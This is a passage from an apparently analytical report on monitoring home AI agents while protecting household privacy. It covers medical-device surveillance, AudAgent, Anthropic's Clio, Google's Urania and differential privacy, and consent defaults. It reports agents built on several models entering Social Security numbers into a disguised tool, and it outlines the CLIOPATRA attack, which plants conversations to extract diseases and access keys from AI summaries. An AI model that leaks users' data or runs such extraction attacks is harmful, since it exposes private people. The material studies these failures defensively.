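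The third source was CareLink, Medtronic's remote monitoring network. Medtronic said at the time that it had run an algorithm over data from more than 25,000 devices to find signs of damaged leads. The Gray Sheet's *Medtronic Fidelis update* reported that CareLink and the hospital study both put failures at 2.3% after 30 months, nearly three times the rate that returned leads suggested. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2007) gave its doctors the equivalent survival rate, 97.7%. A year later, the estimate of failures at 39 months had a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points using CareLink data and as large as 3.6 points in the hospital study.

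Medtronic had already written to doctors in March 2007, before it reported the CareLink analysis, so it seems to have used the network to measure a fault it already suspected rather than to discover one. Such a network doesn't ensure a recall either. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate*, an independent study of Biotronik's Linox leads, found that they also failed often and noted that no recall had followed.

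Removing a lead can be riskier than leaving it, so Medtronic advised most patients to keep leads that still worked. In 2008 it released software that ran on the implant itself, looked for signs of a fracture and sounded a tone from the patient's chest if it found any. *Lead integrity alert algorithm decreases inappropriate shocks* studied 461 leads at a Minneapolis clinic, of which 52 failed. Needless shocks were the first sign of failure in 69% of patients without the software and 17% of those with it.

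*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks*, a small study independent of any manufacturer, found a similar pattern with several kinds of alert. Of the patients with an alert, 9% had needless shocks, compared with 27% of those without one.

Because the software ran on the implant, it could warn a patient even if no data reached Medtronic. But about a third of the Minneapolis patients whose alarm sounded didn't immediately hear or recognise it. A message to the clinic is a useful backup for a patient who is asleep or hard of hearing.

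### Why patients accept it

Few patients in the trials objected strongly enough to leave. Everyone in REM-HF gave written consent, and only 72 of the 1,650 withdrew it, mainly to join other heart failure studies. These people had volunteered for research, however, so their low withdrawal rate doesn't show how many others would have refused.

Collecting data consistently was harder. A year into REM-HF, only 66% of the monitored patients had sent data in at least three-quarters of the weeks. Even with automatic transmission, 241 of the 333 monitored patients in IN-TIME had at least one gap of more than three days. In *Remote Monitoring of Cardiovascular Implantable Devices in the Pediatric Population*, 18% of 198 mostly young patients never sent a remote transmission. Some patients may have disliked being monitored, but others may have gone on holiday or unplugged the transmitter to charge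 a phone.

Monitoring is probably acceptable in large part because a clinician is involved. The patient already knows the clinic, which has a duty of confidentiality and can explain an alarming result. The patient also benefits from sharing the data, because a warning about a broken wire leads to their own treatment. This is close to what Nissenbaum means by information moving in a way that fits its setting.

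But the data reaches the manufacturer's server before it reaches the clinician, which is why Medtronic could analyse 25,000 devices centrally. Patients had joined CareLink so that their clinics could follow them, and Medtronic also used their data to study its product. Many would presumably have approved, since they had the lead being studied in their own chests. They might have felt differently if Medtronic had used the data to set prices or sell them something.

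Patients have complained more publicly about being unable to see the data. Hugo Campos, a Californian with an implanted defibrillator, campaigned for years for access to the data it sent to its maker. He and other patients and researchers asked for an exemption from the US copyright law against breaking digital locks. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions, allowed patients to read the signals that their own implants were already transmitting. A household could also need permission to read its own robot's log if the robot encrypted it so that only the developer could read it.

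Police can also obtain the data. In Ohio, investigators got a warrant for data from the pacemaker of Ross Compton, whose house had burned down in 2016. Compton said he had packed some belongings and thrown them out of a window as the fire spread, but a cardiologist judged this highly improbable based on Compton's heart rhythms. In 2017 a judge rejected the argument that using the data violated Compton's rights, but Compton died before trial. He had accepted the pacemaker as treatment, and a doctor's involvement did not keep its data out of a criminal case.

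### When the device contains AI

An AI-enabled device can get worse without breaking. Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans was trained on images from one type of scanner, and the hospital switches to another type. The program may then miss more strokes, but each miss will look like an ordinary difficult case. Doctors would have no clear malfunction to report, so MAUDE might never show the decline.

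On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says the agency wanted practical ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it also asked what should trigger a reassessment, where the data should come from and how to protect patients' privacy. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

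The FDA said it was not announcing new expectations for manufacturers in the request. The older reporting duty, still in force in June 2026, applies only to events that a manufacturer knows about, so a company that never measures whether its AI's performance has declined may have nothing to report.

### What carries over to a home agent

Some of these practices would barely reduce a household's privacy. The FDA requires medical devices to carry a code that identifies the product, and Shuren said that national monitoring would be impossible without it. Every report about a home agent could likewise state the model and software version without naming the family. Developers could also copy MedSun by recruiting a few hundred willing households and regularly asking them about problems, which would probably uncover some faults that sensors miss.

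The lead software suggests a good order for warnings. A robot that detects a weakening grip can tell the people in the room first and send the developer a short fault code as a backup. Developers should be more careful about copying IN-TIME's response to missing transmissions. A clinic has good reason to phone a heart patient whose implant has stopped transmitting, but a family may have disconnected its robot for the evening for privacy.

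The clinician is much harder to replace. A nurse could perhaps receive alerts from a robot that helps an older person at home, but most families have no professional who knows them, owes them confidentiality and understands the machine. An independent custodian could hold the data, though it wouldn't know the family the way a clinic knows its patients.

Monitoring a consumer agent also benefits the person monitored less directly than monitoring an implant does. If a developer learns from one family's log that its agent misreads invoices, most of the benefit goes to other families, and the first may already have lost money. Asking people to share their logs is reasonable, but it is closer to asking them to join a study than to offering them treatment. A robot in a shared home also usually records people who haven't agreed to it, whereas an implant records only the patient who has.

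Home agents are much easier to repair than implanted medical devices. About 27,000 Americans still had a Sprint Fidelis lead in April 2024, more than 16 years after Medtronic stopped distributing it. Medtronic's notice *Potential Conductor Wire Fracture* (2007, since updated) estimates that only 63.5% of the leads survive 15 years. By contrast, a developer can often withdraw a faulty software version within days. An early warning could therefore prevent more of the harm than it did for these patients, and the developer would have less reason to keep a household's data for years.

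## Can developers find faults without seeing into the home?

A home agent could check itself for faults, as Medtronic's lead software did, and report only exceptions to its developer. Engineers can also learn from many users while hiding each one, using methods such as AI-written summaries and counts with random noise added. These methods all reduce what a developer sees of a household, but they also hide some faults.

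### Checking on the device

In the simplest arrangement, software in the home checks everything the agent does against a list of rules and sends the company a report only when the agent breaks one. This protects a household best if the agent's model also runs in the home. If the model runs elsewhere, the company still receives the household's data, and local checks only give it less reason to keep a copy.

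A jolt sets off a car's crash recorder, but many of an agent's mistakes involve nothing similar. Developers would need other triggers, and each would miss some mistakes.

| Trigger | What the developer might receive | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a payment above its limit | The rule, the software version and the number of attempts | Forty unwanted purchases, each below the limit |
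| Someone presses the emergency stop | Joint positions and grip force for the last ten seconds | A robot that hurts a toddler when no adult is nearby |
| The agent tries to send a medical document outside the family | The rule and the type of tool | A medical letter that the software doesn't recognise as medical |
| The user cancels or reverses an action | The type of action and the time until the reversal | A mistake that nobody notices |

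Some triggers would also produce many false reports. If somebody in each of 100,000 homes presses the emergency stop by accident once a year, the developer will get about 270 false reports a day. Even a short report can reveal something private, since an emergency stop at 2 a.m. means somebody was awake and perhaps frightened. The device could hold minor reports for a week and send them together without exact times, but a developer would want to hear about an injury immediately.

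*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a research tool that checks a software agent in this way. The tool tests whether the agent's handling of data matches a company's privacy policy or the user's own rules. It is designed for agents whose control software runs on the user's computer, though the language model and tools such as web search may run elsewhere.

AudAgent first uses several language models to turn the privacy policy into rules about which data the company may collect, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. It adopts a rule only if enough of the models agree. If four models each judge a rule correctly 80% of the time, and three of them vote to include it, the chance that it belongs is about 94%. That calculation assumes the models' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

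AudAgent then reads the traffic between the agent, the model and outside services. A small program on the user's computer picks out sensitive items, such as email addresses, and AudAgent checks each one against the rules. In one test, a user forbade an agent to share personal email addresses with outside tools, then asked it to complete a friend's contact details. The agent put the friend's email address into a web search, and AudAgent flagged it. AudAgent can also block such a message before it is sent.

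Zheng and colleagues also tested how agents based on four companies' models handled US Social Security numbers, which criminals can use for identity theft. All four refused to enter a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents using Claude and Google's Gemini went ahead without a warning, the one using DeepSeek asked for confirmation, and only the one using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused. AudAgent's built-in rule against disclosing these numbers blocked such attempts by any of the four.

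A developer could learn of this fault without receiving anybody's number. The name of the rule, the software version and the type of tool would be enough to start an investigation. AudAgent reports to the user, but a similar program could send those three facts to the developer.

AudAgent checks privacy rather than safety in general. It would not flag an agent that ordered forty bottles of detergent, as long as the agent sent no forbidden data to the shop. It also can't monitor what a company does with data on its own servers, and its test of purpose is crude because it checks only whether the agent used the data for the task.

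### Faults that no trigger foresees

Local rules can detect only faults that somebody has anticipated. The agent in the earlier example, which misunderstood a remark about a child's allergy, could order biscuits containing nuts without breaking any rule. The order would be within budget and from a familiar shop, and no private document would leave the house.

A developer could instead put a second AI model in the home to check the agent's log each night for anything odd. This would catch more, but a model small enough to run on a household device may not be good at it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as a reason for analysing data on servers, along with the heavy load that such models place on a device. If each alarm sent the developer an excerpt from the log, false alarms would reveal fragments of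 ordinary family life.

### Summaries written by AI

For agents that run on a company's servers, the data has already left the home, so the aim is to learn from it without letting staff read it. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details.
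2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model audits the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

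An analyst might therefore learn that 4,000 conversations were about planning school lunches, but not whose they were. The method costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category. They also checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

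Clio can find problems that are invisible in any one conversation. It once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and banned them. If thousands of home agents were double-booking dental appointments, a similar system could probably reveal the pattern without anyone defining a trigger for it.

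Such a system is less reliable for measuring how common a fault is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the model tends to describe minor problems in strong language and may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks it to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that these mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster.

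Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The share could be much higher for home agents. If an agent orders groceries, replies to the school and unlocks the door for a plumber in a single session, the system may put the whole session in a cluster about groceries.

### An attack on the summaries

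Clio's protections depend largely on AI models following instructions to leave out private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could defeat all of these protections in a laboratory test. The researchers built a local copy of Clio from its published description, invented 100 medical conversations as targets, and mixed these with real chats from a public collection. They did not attack Anthropic's live system or real patients.

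The attacker in the experiment knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's disease. It planted its own conversations among those the system would analyse, then read the resulting summaries. In the best case, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets, and about 98% of those answers were correct.

That result came from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. With Anthropic's Claude models, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of the targets, though it was right every time. These tests used about 1,000 conversations, and targets were better protected in a larger set. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack worked on 2% of the targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms for each.

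Across the models, the attack exposed a disease in 163 summaries. In the final audit, the AI auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half of them its top mark. Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on 100 artificial conversations about programming and recovered secret access keys from 56. A home agent's records might similarly contain a door code.

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was and acknowledged the risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, it published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through the system. The groups received only clusters and counts, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster first.

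Anthropic also had a laboratory at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify people from the published clusters. The testers couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant them. They would also have to be randomly sampled from an enormous amount of traffic and pass both automated and human review.

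Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. They argue that if outside researchers can design studies and the results are published, those researchers and their acquaintances have the means and a motive to plant conversations. The system's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough of them, perhaps millions. They point to reports that malicious users already do this.

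The researchers are right that the Imperial testers, who worked from finished clusters, had no chance to plant anything. But their own results at 100,000 conversations suggest that an ordinary Claude user faces little danger. Customers of a home-agent company might face more, because a company with 100,000 households has much less traffic in which to hide any one of them, and an attacker who used to live in the house would know far more than one symptom.

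### Noise added in each home

Differential privacy replaces these judgements about attackers with a mathematical limit. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, which compares a set of records with the same set minus one record. The probability of any given result with the record must be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a very small allowance, δ. A smaller value of ε, the privacy parameter, means stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, one home's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

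The oldest way to achieve this is randomised response, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of a million robots left the gas on last month. With a privacy parameter of 1, each robot reports the true answer with a probability of 73.1% and the opposite answer with a probability of 26.9%. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, as the definition requires.

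A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one home. If the developer had put the chance that a particular robot had left the gas on at 1%, a "yes" from that robot would raise the estimate to only about 2.7%.

Across a million homes, however, the number of false answers is fairly predictable. If no robot left the gas on, the developer should receive about 268,900 false yeses. If 50 did, it should receive about 23 more yeses. But the number of yeses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 443. The developer estimates the number of faulty robots by dividing the surplus yeses by 0.462, the difference between 73.1% and 26.9%. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.462 gives the estimate's standard error, about 960 robots.

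Fifty robots that left the gas on would therefore go undetected. About 1,900 would have to do so before the estimate was two standard errors above zero. Adding more homes lets developers detect faults that affect a smaller share of them, but the number of affected homes needed rises, because the error in the estimated count grows with the square root of the total number of homes.

| Homes reporting | Standard error if each home adds noise | Standard error if one party adds noise to the total |
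|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 303 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 960 | 1.4 |

Repeated questions weaken the protection that noise provides. If a robot answers "Does a child live here?" with fresh noise every day for a month, its most common answer will be correct about 99% of the time. Telemetry normally continues for years, so a developer that promises a privacy parameter of 1 should say whether that covers one report, one month or the life of the robot.

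### Noise added to the total

The last column of the table shows how much better the developer would do if someone added up the true answers first and put noise only on the total. With the same privacy parameter, a true count of 50 dangerous robots would usually appear as a number between 47 and 53. But whoever adds up the answers must hold every home's true answer, and would be exposed to hackers, curious employees and court orders.

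Secure aggregation computes the total without anyone holding the separate answers. In a simple version, two robots share a secret random number, which one adds to its answer and the other subtracts from its own. Each altered answer looks meaningless alone, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds all the answers together. Each robot can also add a little noise to its answer. With a million homes, the noise from each can be about a thousandth as large as the noise needed in the total.

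Earlier versions of secure aggregation required devices to stay online for several rounds of messages, which is a problem for a robot that a family may switch off. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system in which each device sends a single encrypted message. The server adds up the messages while they are still encrypted, and small groups of devices hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt the total. Google plans to use this with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports checks for unwanted content on the phone itself. Engineers would learn how well the checks work without seeing the content that triggered them.

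Secure aggregation is good at adding up numbers, but it can't analyze a long activity log to find what went wrong. For that, Cheu and colleagues use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in a trusted execution environment, gives the decryption key only to those programs.

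Inside, a language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* gives "is the user frustrated?" as an example. Staff can see a result only after the software has counted the answers and added noise. Outsiders can inspect the code and check a public log of the programs that Google has authorised. Google already uses the system, including for the Recorder app on Pixel phones.

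Sealed hardware can still leak information. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an observer might learn something from the size of an encrypted file, a program's running time or its pattern of memory use. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep discovering such leaks, so their design adds encryption that would protect the data even if the hardware failed. The hardware's guarantees and the household's trust also depend on the chip maker not colluding with the company that runs the server.

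A less obvious weakness is that staff can ask any question, even though the system limits how much they can learn about one upload. The public list gives the amount of noise but not the question the language model answers, because the privacy guarantee holds for any question. Slides on the system, published by USENIX, describe this as "Any prompt in". A developer could collect logs for safety and then ask whether households were thinking of buying a new sofa. It would get only a noisy count, but many families would still consider that a broken promise. The developer could fix this by publishing its questions.

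### What Urania gains and loses

Liu and colleagues built Urania at Google to do roughly what Clio does, but with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents it mainly as a way to learn what people use chatbots for.

Urania groups similar conversations using a clustering method that includes noise. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. A model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone, so an instruction hidden in one conversation cannot make it reveal another.

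The drawback is that Urania's summaries omit many topics. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each parameter below is the total of the noise settings for all of Urania's steps.

| Setting | Total privacy parameter | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
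| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives a much weaker guarantee than the parameter of 1 in the gas example. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics were lost, but they think a better clustering method might keep some of them. The remaining summaries were not obviously worse than the ordinary ones. An AI judge preferred them in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both kinds very low marks when it scored them separately.

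Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With a privacy parameter of 25, which they consider inadequate for real use, the attacker was right 48% of the time when the system ran on Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. With a parameter of 50 and Qwen models, the attacker was still right every time. A weak formal guarantee can therefore help in practice, but customers learn very little when a developer advertises differential privacy without giving the parameter.

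Google has since used Urania with a much stricter privacy limit. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images, with a total privacy parameter of at most 0.04. They could still describe hundreds of clusters, such as floor plans and product photographs on white backgrounds. But they excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. This is enough to study popular uses, but a fault affecting 40 conversations would not have had its own cluster.

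The guarantee in both studies covers a single conversation, not a person or a household. If a family had 100 conversations in Google's sample, the family's limit would be 100 × 0.04, or 4, which means a result could be up to about 55 times as likely with that family's data as without it. Home agents would probably need a guarantee for the whole household, because a week of sessions can reveal much more than a single session. Urania also protects only the output of the analysis, and the company still holds the original conversations.

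### Why rare faults are so hard to find privately

Safety work often looks for a single dangerous case, but privacy methods are meant to conceal individual cases. According to Tamkin and colleagues, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off two of the protections described above, so these runs do not discard small clusters or audit the summaries. A few authorised employees can also trace the results back to individual accounts. Staff could not otherwise find and ban people who break the rules. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio as "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as one case of extreme misuse.

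Differential privacy, by definition, limits how reliably a developer can detect a fault in a single home. Suppose a developer sets an alarm that goes off by chance 1% of the time. With a privacy parameter of 1, adding one home where the robot left the gas on can raise that probability to at most about 2.7%. Better engineering can't raise this limit, because a system that reliably revealed the one home would no longer be differentially private. The limit loosens quickly as more homes are affected. With three such homes, the alarm could go off up to about 20% of the time, and with five, the definition no longer rules out a reliable alarm.

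The problem is therefore worst for the rarest faults. Across 100,000 homes, the monthly total for the one-in-10-million mistake discussed earlier would normally be zero or one, and noise of 1.4 would hide it.

New kinds of fault are harder to find than familiar ones. If a developer has already listed "gas left on" as a category, the software can publish a noisy count for it even when the true number is small. But if a language model creates categories as it reads, a category's name can itself reveal a secret, so the software has to withhold the name until enough homes share it. Under one standard rule, with a privacy parameter of 1 and a δ of one in a million, a category needs a noisy count of about 14 before it appears. In an example from the USENIX slides, the system releases the common label "Business Meeting" but withholds the rare label "Alien encounter". The first report of a new kind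 of robot accident would also be withheld.

Stronger privacy protection usually makes faults harder to find. After the Imperial audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster for future studies. A higher minimum makes it harder to identify anyone, but it also hides any fault that affects fewer users than that.

Developers can partly avoid the conflict by using different methods to find the first case and to count the rest. Suppose one family discovers the biscuits containing nuts and chooses to send the developer the relevant part of its log. The developer learns that the agent mishandles remarks about allergies, and sends a query to every other home to check whether the agent has stored an allergy that contradicts what the family said. Each device searches its own log and returns yes or no. With secure aggregation and a little added noise, the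 developer learns that about 50 homes in a million have the fault, but not which ones. It can then send the correction to every home.

This method works only if each device keeps a log that goes back far enough to include the original remark, and a burglar or a former partner might find that log. The developer also needs to publish its questions, because a device that can search its log for allergies can search it for anything else. The method still depends on one family noticing the mistake and being willing to share it.

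## Will users opt out, and does it matter if they do?

When one family reports that its agent bought biscuits containing nuts, the correction protects every other family with the same agent. But each family has little reason to share its data, because it alone bears the loss of privacy while nearly all of the safety benefit goes to others. Economists call this a free-rider problem, since people can share in the benefit without contributing to it.

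Suppose 100,000 homes use an agent, and a year of data from each home prevents $20 of harm, spread evenly across all the homes. A family that shares its data therefore gets back only a fiftieth of a cent of that benefit. If sharing costs the family the equivalent of $5 in lost privacy, refusing is reasonable. But if every family refuses, each loses the $20 of protection that everyone's data combined would have given it, in order to avoid a $5 cost.

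The argument against opting out is weaker when a developer already has plenty of reports. A few hundred volunteers can expose a common fault, so the owner of the 90,000th home does little harm to that search by opting out. Extra homes matter most for finding rare faults.

It also fails if the household gets something directly in return. A family with a toddler might value a warning that its own robot's grip is weakening at more than $5. It fails too if the household gives up very little. Few people would calculate whether sharing a grip-error code costs them more than a fiftieth of a cent, and many will do a small favour for strangers if they lose almost nothing by it.

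### What people do when asked

The default setting strongly affects how many people share data. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined about 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals that tell AI companies not to train on their content. When a web platform switched the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. That default restricted the use of data, but people probably also tend to keep a default that shares it.

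*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this by how people weigh gains and losses. When a product tracks people by default, they see privacy as an extra they must pay for, and few do. Few accept the compensation offered for tracking when the product is private by default, because they then see tracking as a loss.

Apple ran the largest public test of whether users opt out in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a shift from opt-out to opt-in. In a survey days after the launch, 47% of respondents said they were allowing tracking. Soon afterwards, the analytics firm Flurry found that only 4% of 2.5 million daily US users actually were, according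 to Friedman's *Only 4% of U.S. iOS users choose to be tracked*.

Later figures are much higher, partly because firms count different people. Adjust, another analytics firm, put the opt-in rate at 16% in May 2021 and 25% in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. By the second quarter of 2025, Adjust reported 35%. That figure counts only people who saw the prompt, not those who had set their phones to block all such requests. IT Brief UK reported rates from a third firm, AppsFlyer, of 47% in Germany and just under 51% in France. Advertising is an unpopular reason for collecting data, so a request for safety data might get a higher opt-in rate than any of these.

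The wording of the request also affects how many people agree. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt that Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own personalised advertising. The prompt for other companies lowered the share who agreed by 12.4 percentage points.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found in an experiment that a default favouring privacy roughly halved the odds that people accepted cookies, and that making it harder to accept reduced the odds by 62%. People felt more in control of their data when the design made one of the options harder to choose. A developer therefore can't show that a consent screen is fair just by asking customers whether they felt in control.

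Data on AI assistants is thinner, but it suggests many people don't know what they are agreeing to. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on them. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. People who knew the training policy used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and this knowledge predicted their behaviour better than concern did.

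The company behind the AI coding tool Cursor says in Willison (2025) that half of its users have privacy mode on, which is an unusually high share. But Cursor's *Privacy and data* says the mode is on by default for teams, so many of those users may never have chosen it.

### How Go lost its default

The programming language Go is a well-documented case of a company trying to make telemetry modest enough that users would leave it on. In February 2023 Russ Cox, who led the Go project at Google, proposed collecting simple counts from the tools that programmers use to write and build Go software. One count would show how often a tool redid work instead of reusing a saved result. The reports would contain no user identifiers and no text that the server didn't already have. The tools would send nothing for at least a week after installation, and users could turn the system off with one command.

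Cox started with the question he wanted to answer, then worked out how much data he needed. He calculated that estimating a percentage to within one point, with 99% confidence, would take about 16,000 reports. The standard worst-case formula, n = z²/(4E²), gives a sample size of about 16,600, where the margin of error E is 0.01 and z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence.

That number hardly changes as the number of users grows. If a million computers took part, the system could choose 1.6% of them at random each week, and each computer would send a report about once every 14 months. Each participant would therefore send less data as more people took part.

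Cox (2023) acknowledged the free-rider problem in *Go and telemetry*, writing that "the direct benefits it confers fall on other users". He argued that one person opting out would make little difference, but that if 99% did, the Go team would make mistakes that hurt everyone. He expected few people to opt in, mostly experts. He also thought companies often used an opt-in checkbox to justify collecting far more than they needed.

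Many programmers objected anyway. Some said they would never accept telemetry that was on by default, whatever it contained. Others worried that their employers' compliance departments would forbid it, or didn't trust Google to ignore the IP addresses its servers would receive. The proposal drew hundreds of replies and reactions in under two days. On February 24, just over two weeks after announcing the plan, Cox made the system opt-in.

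Filippo Valsorda, a programmer who had supported the original plan, called the result "dramatically less useful and marginally more invasive". It is more invasive because each volunteer in a small group must send reports more often to reach the same total. Valsorda also wrote that most critics he engaged with were attacking a design that nobody had proposed.

The first results partly bore out Cox's prediction. Findley (2024), in *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, reports that about 100 users enabled uploading after the October 2023 launch in gopls, a program that helps code editors work with Go. They sent almost no data from Windows computers. The team then added a prompt in the editor VS Code. After the prompt had reached 5% of VS Code's Go users, the sample grew to about 1,800 a week, but VS Code users were now overrepresented.

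Even a random sample of 1,800 would have a margin of error of about three points, and no formula corrects for an unrepresentative sample.

Yet telemetry from this small, skewed group was very good at exposing bugs. It showed the program reaching many places in the code that the team had marked as unreachable. Some of the resulting faults were minor errors that users might have noticed but probably wouldn't have reported. When gopls began reporting its own crashes, only a handful of participants had a version that could do so, but their reports still exposed two bugs. Data from volunteers can therefore show that a fault exists, even if it can't show how common the fault is. In November 2026, Go was still collecting uploads only from people who had opted in.

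### When the choice disappears

Companies can also change or remove a privacy setting after people have bought a product. Amazon let users of some Echo speakers choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed the audio of their requests on the device. It withdrew the option on March 28, 2025, explaining that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on its cloud servers. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, Amazon moved the people who used it to "Don't save recordings". Their audio would now go to Amazon, which promised not to keep it.

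The change affected few people. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used the option, but this is poor evidence that the rest didn't care, because most of them could never have turned it on. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* points out that only three Echo models could process audio locally. The option was also limited to US customers with devices set to English. According to WashU, people who chose not to save recordings lost much of what Alexa's Voice ID offers, such as personalised help.

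Defaults on AI assistants have changed in the same direction. Anthropic used to train on Claude users' conversations only if they opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how, from September 2025, Anthropic could do so unless users opted out, and could still process some content from those who did. Anthropic also extended storage to five years for users who allow training and kept it at 30 days for those who decline. Meta went further, offering no opt-out when it began using Meta AI conversations to personalise advertising in December 2025, according to PPC Land.

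Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, gives customers no choice about recording. It began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in late July 2026, at $30 for a visit of up to an hour. In August the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that the robots film throughout each visit and that customers can't turn the cameras off. Euronews (2026) later reported that, under Tau's privacy policy, cameras on the robot's head and wrists record continuously, and the robot also collects depth data on the layout of rooms. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* adds that Tau doesn't blur faces and keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it.

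The lack of an off switch is partly understandable, because a Tau employee steers the robot remotely and needs to see the room. The microphones are off, and the robot enters bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer allows it. But the employee needs only live video. Tau stores the video to train robots that will need less human help, and it doesn't offer the service without recording. A customer who objects can close off a room, ask Tau to delete the video afterwards, or choose not to use the service.

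### How missing homes distort the numbers

If the homes that opt out were just like the rest, the developer would lose some precision but could still estimate how often incidents happen. Selection bias arises when they differ. Suppose 100,000 homes have a robot and 20% opt out. The homes that opt out have 5 incidents a month per 10,000 homes, while the rest have 1.

The developer sees 8 incidents in 80,000 homes, a rate of 1 per 10,000. It doesn't see the 10 incidents in the other 20,000 homes, a rate of 5 per 10,000. The true rate is 18 incidents in 100,000 homes, or 1.8 per 10,000, so the developer's figure is 44% too low. If it had decided to withdraw any version with a rate above 1.5 per 10,000, it would leave this one on sale.

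Selling more robots doesn't reduce the error if the same share of homes opts out, because the error comes from differences between the homes that report and those that don't. If a share q of homes opts out and their incident rate is r times that of the others, the developer understates the true rate by a fraction q(r − 1)/(1 + q(r − 1)).

| Share opting out | Half as risky as the rest | Twice as risky | Five times as risky |
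|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% too high | 17% too low | 44% too low |
| 50% | 33% too high | 33% too low | 67% too low |
| 80% | 67% too high | 44% too low | 76% too low |

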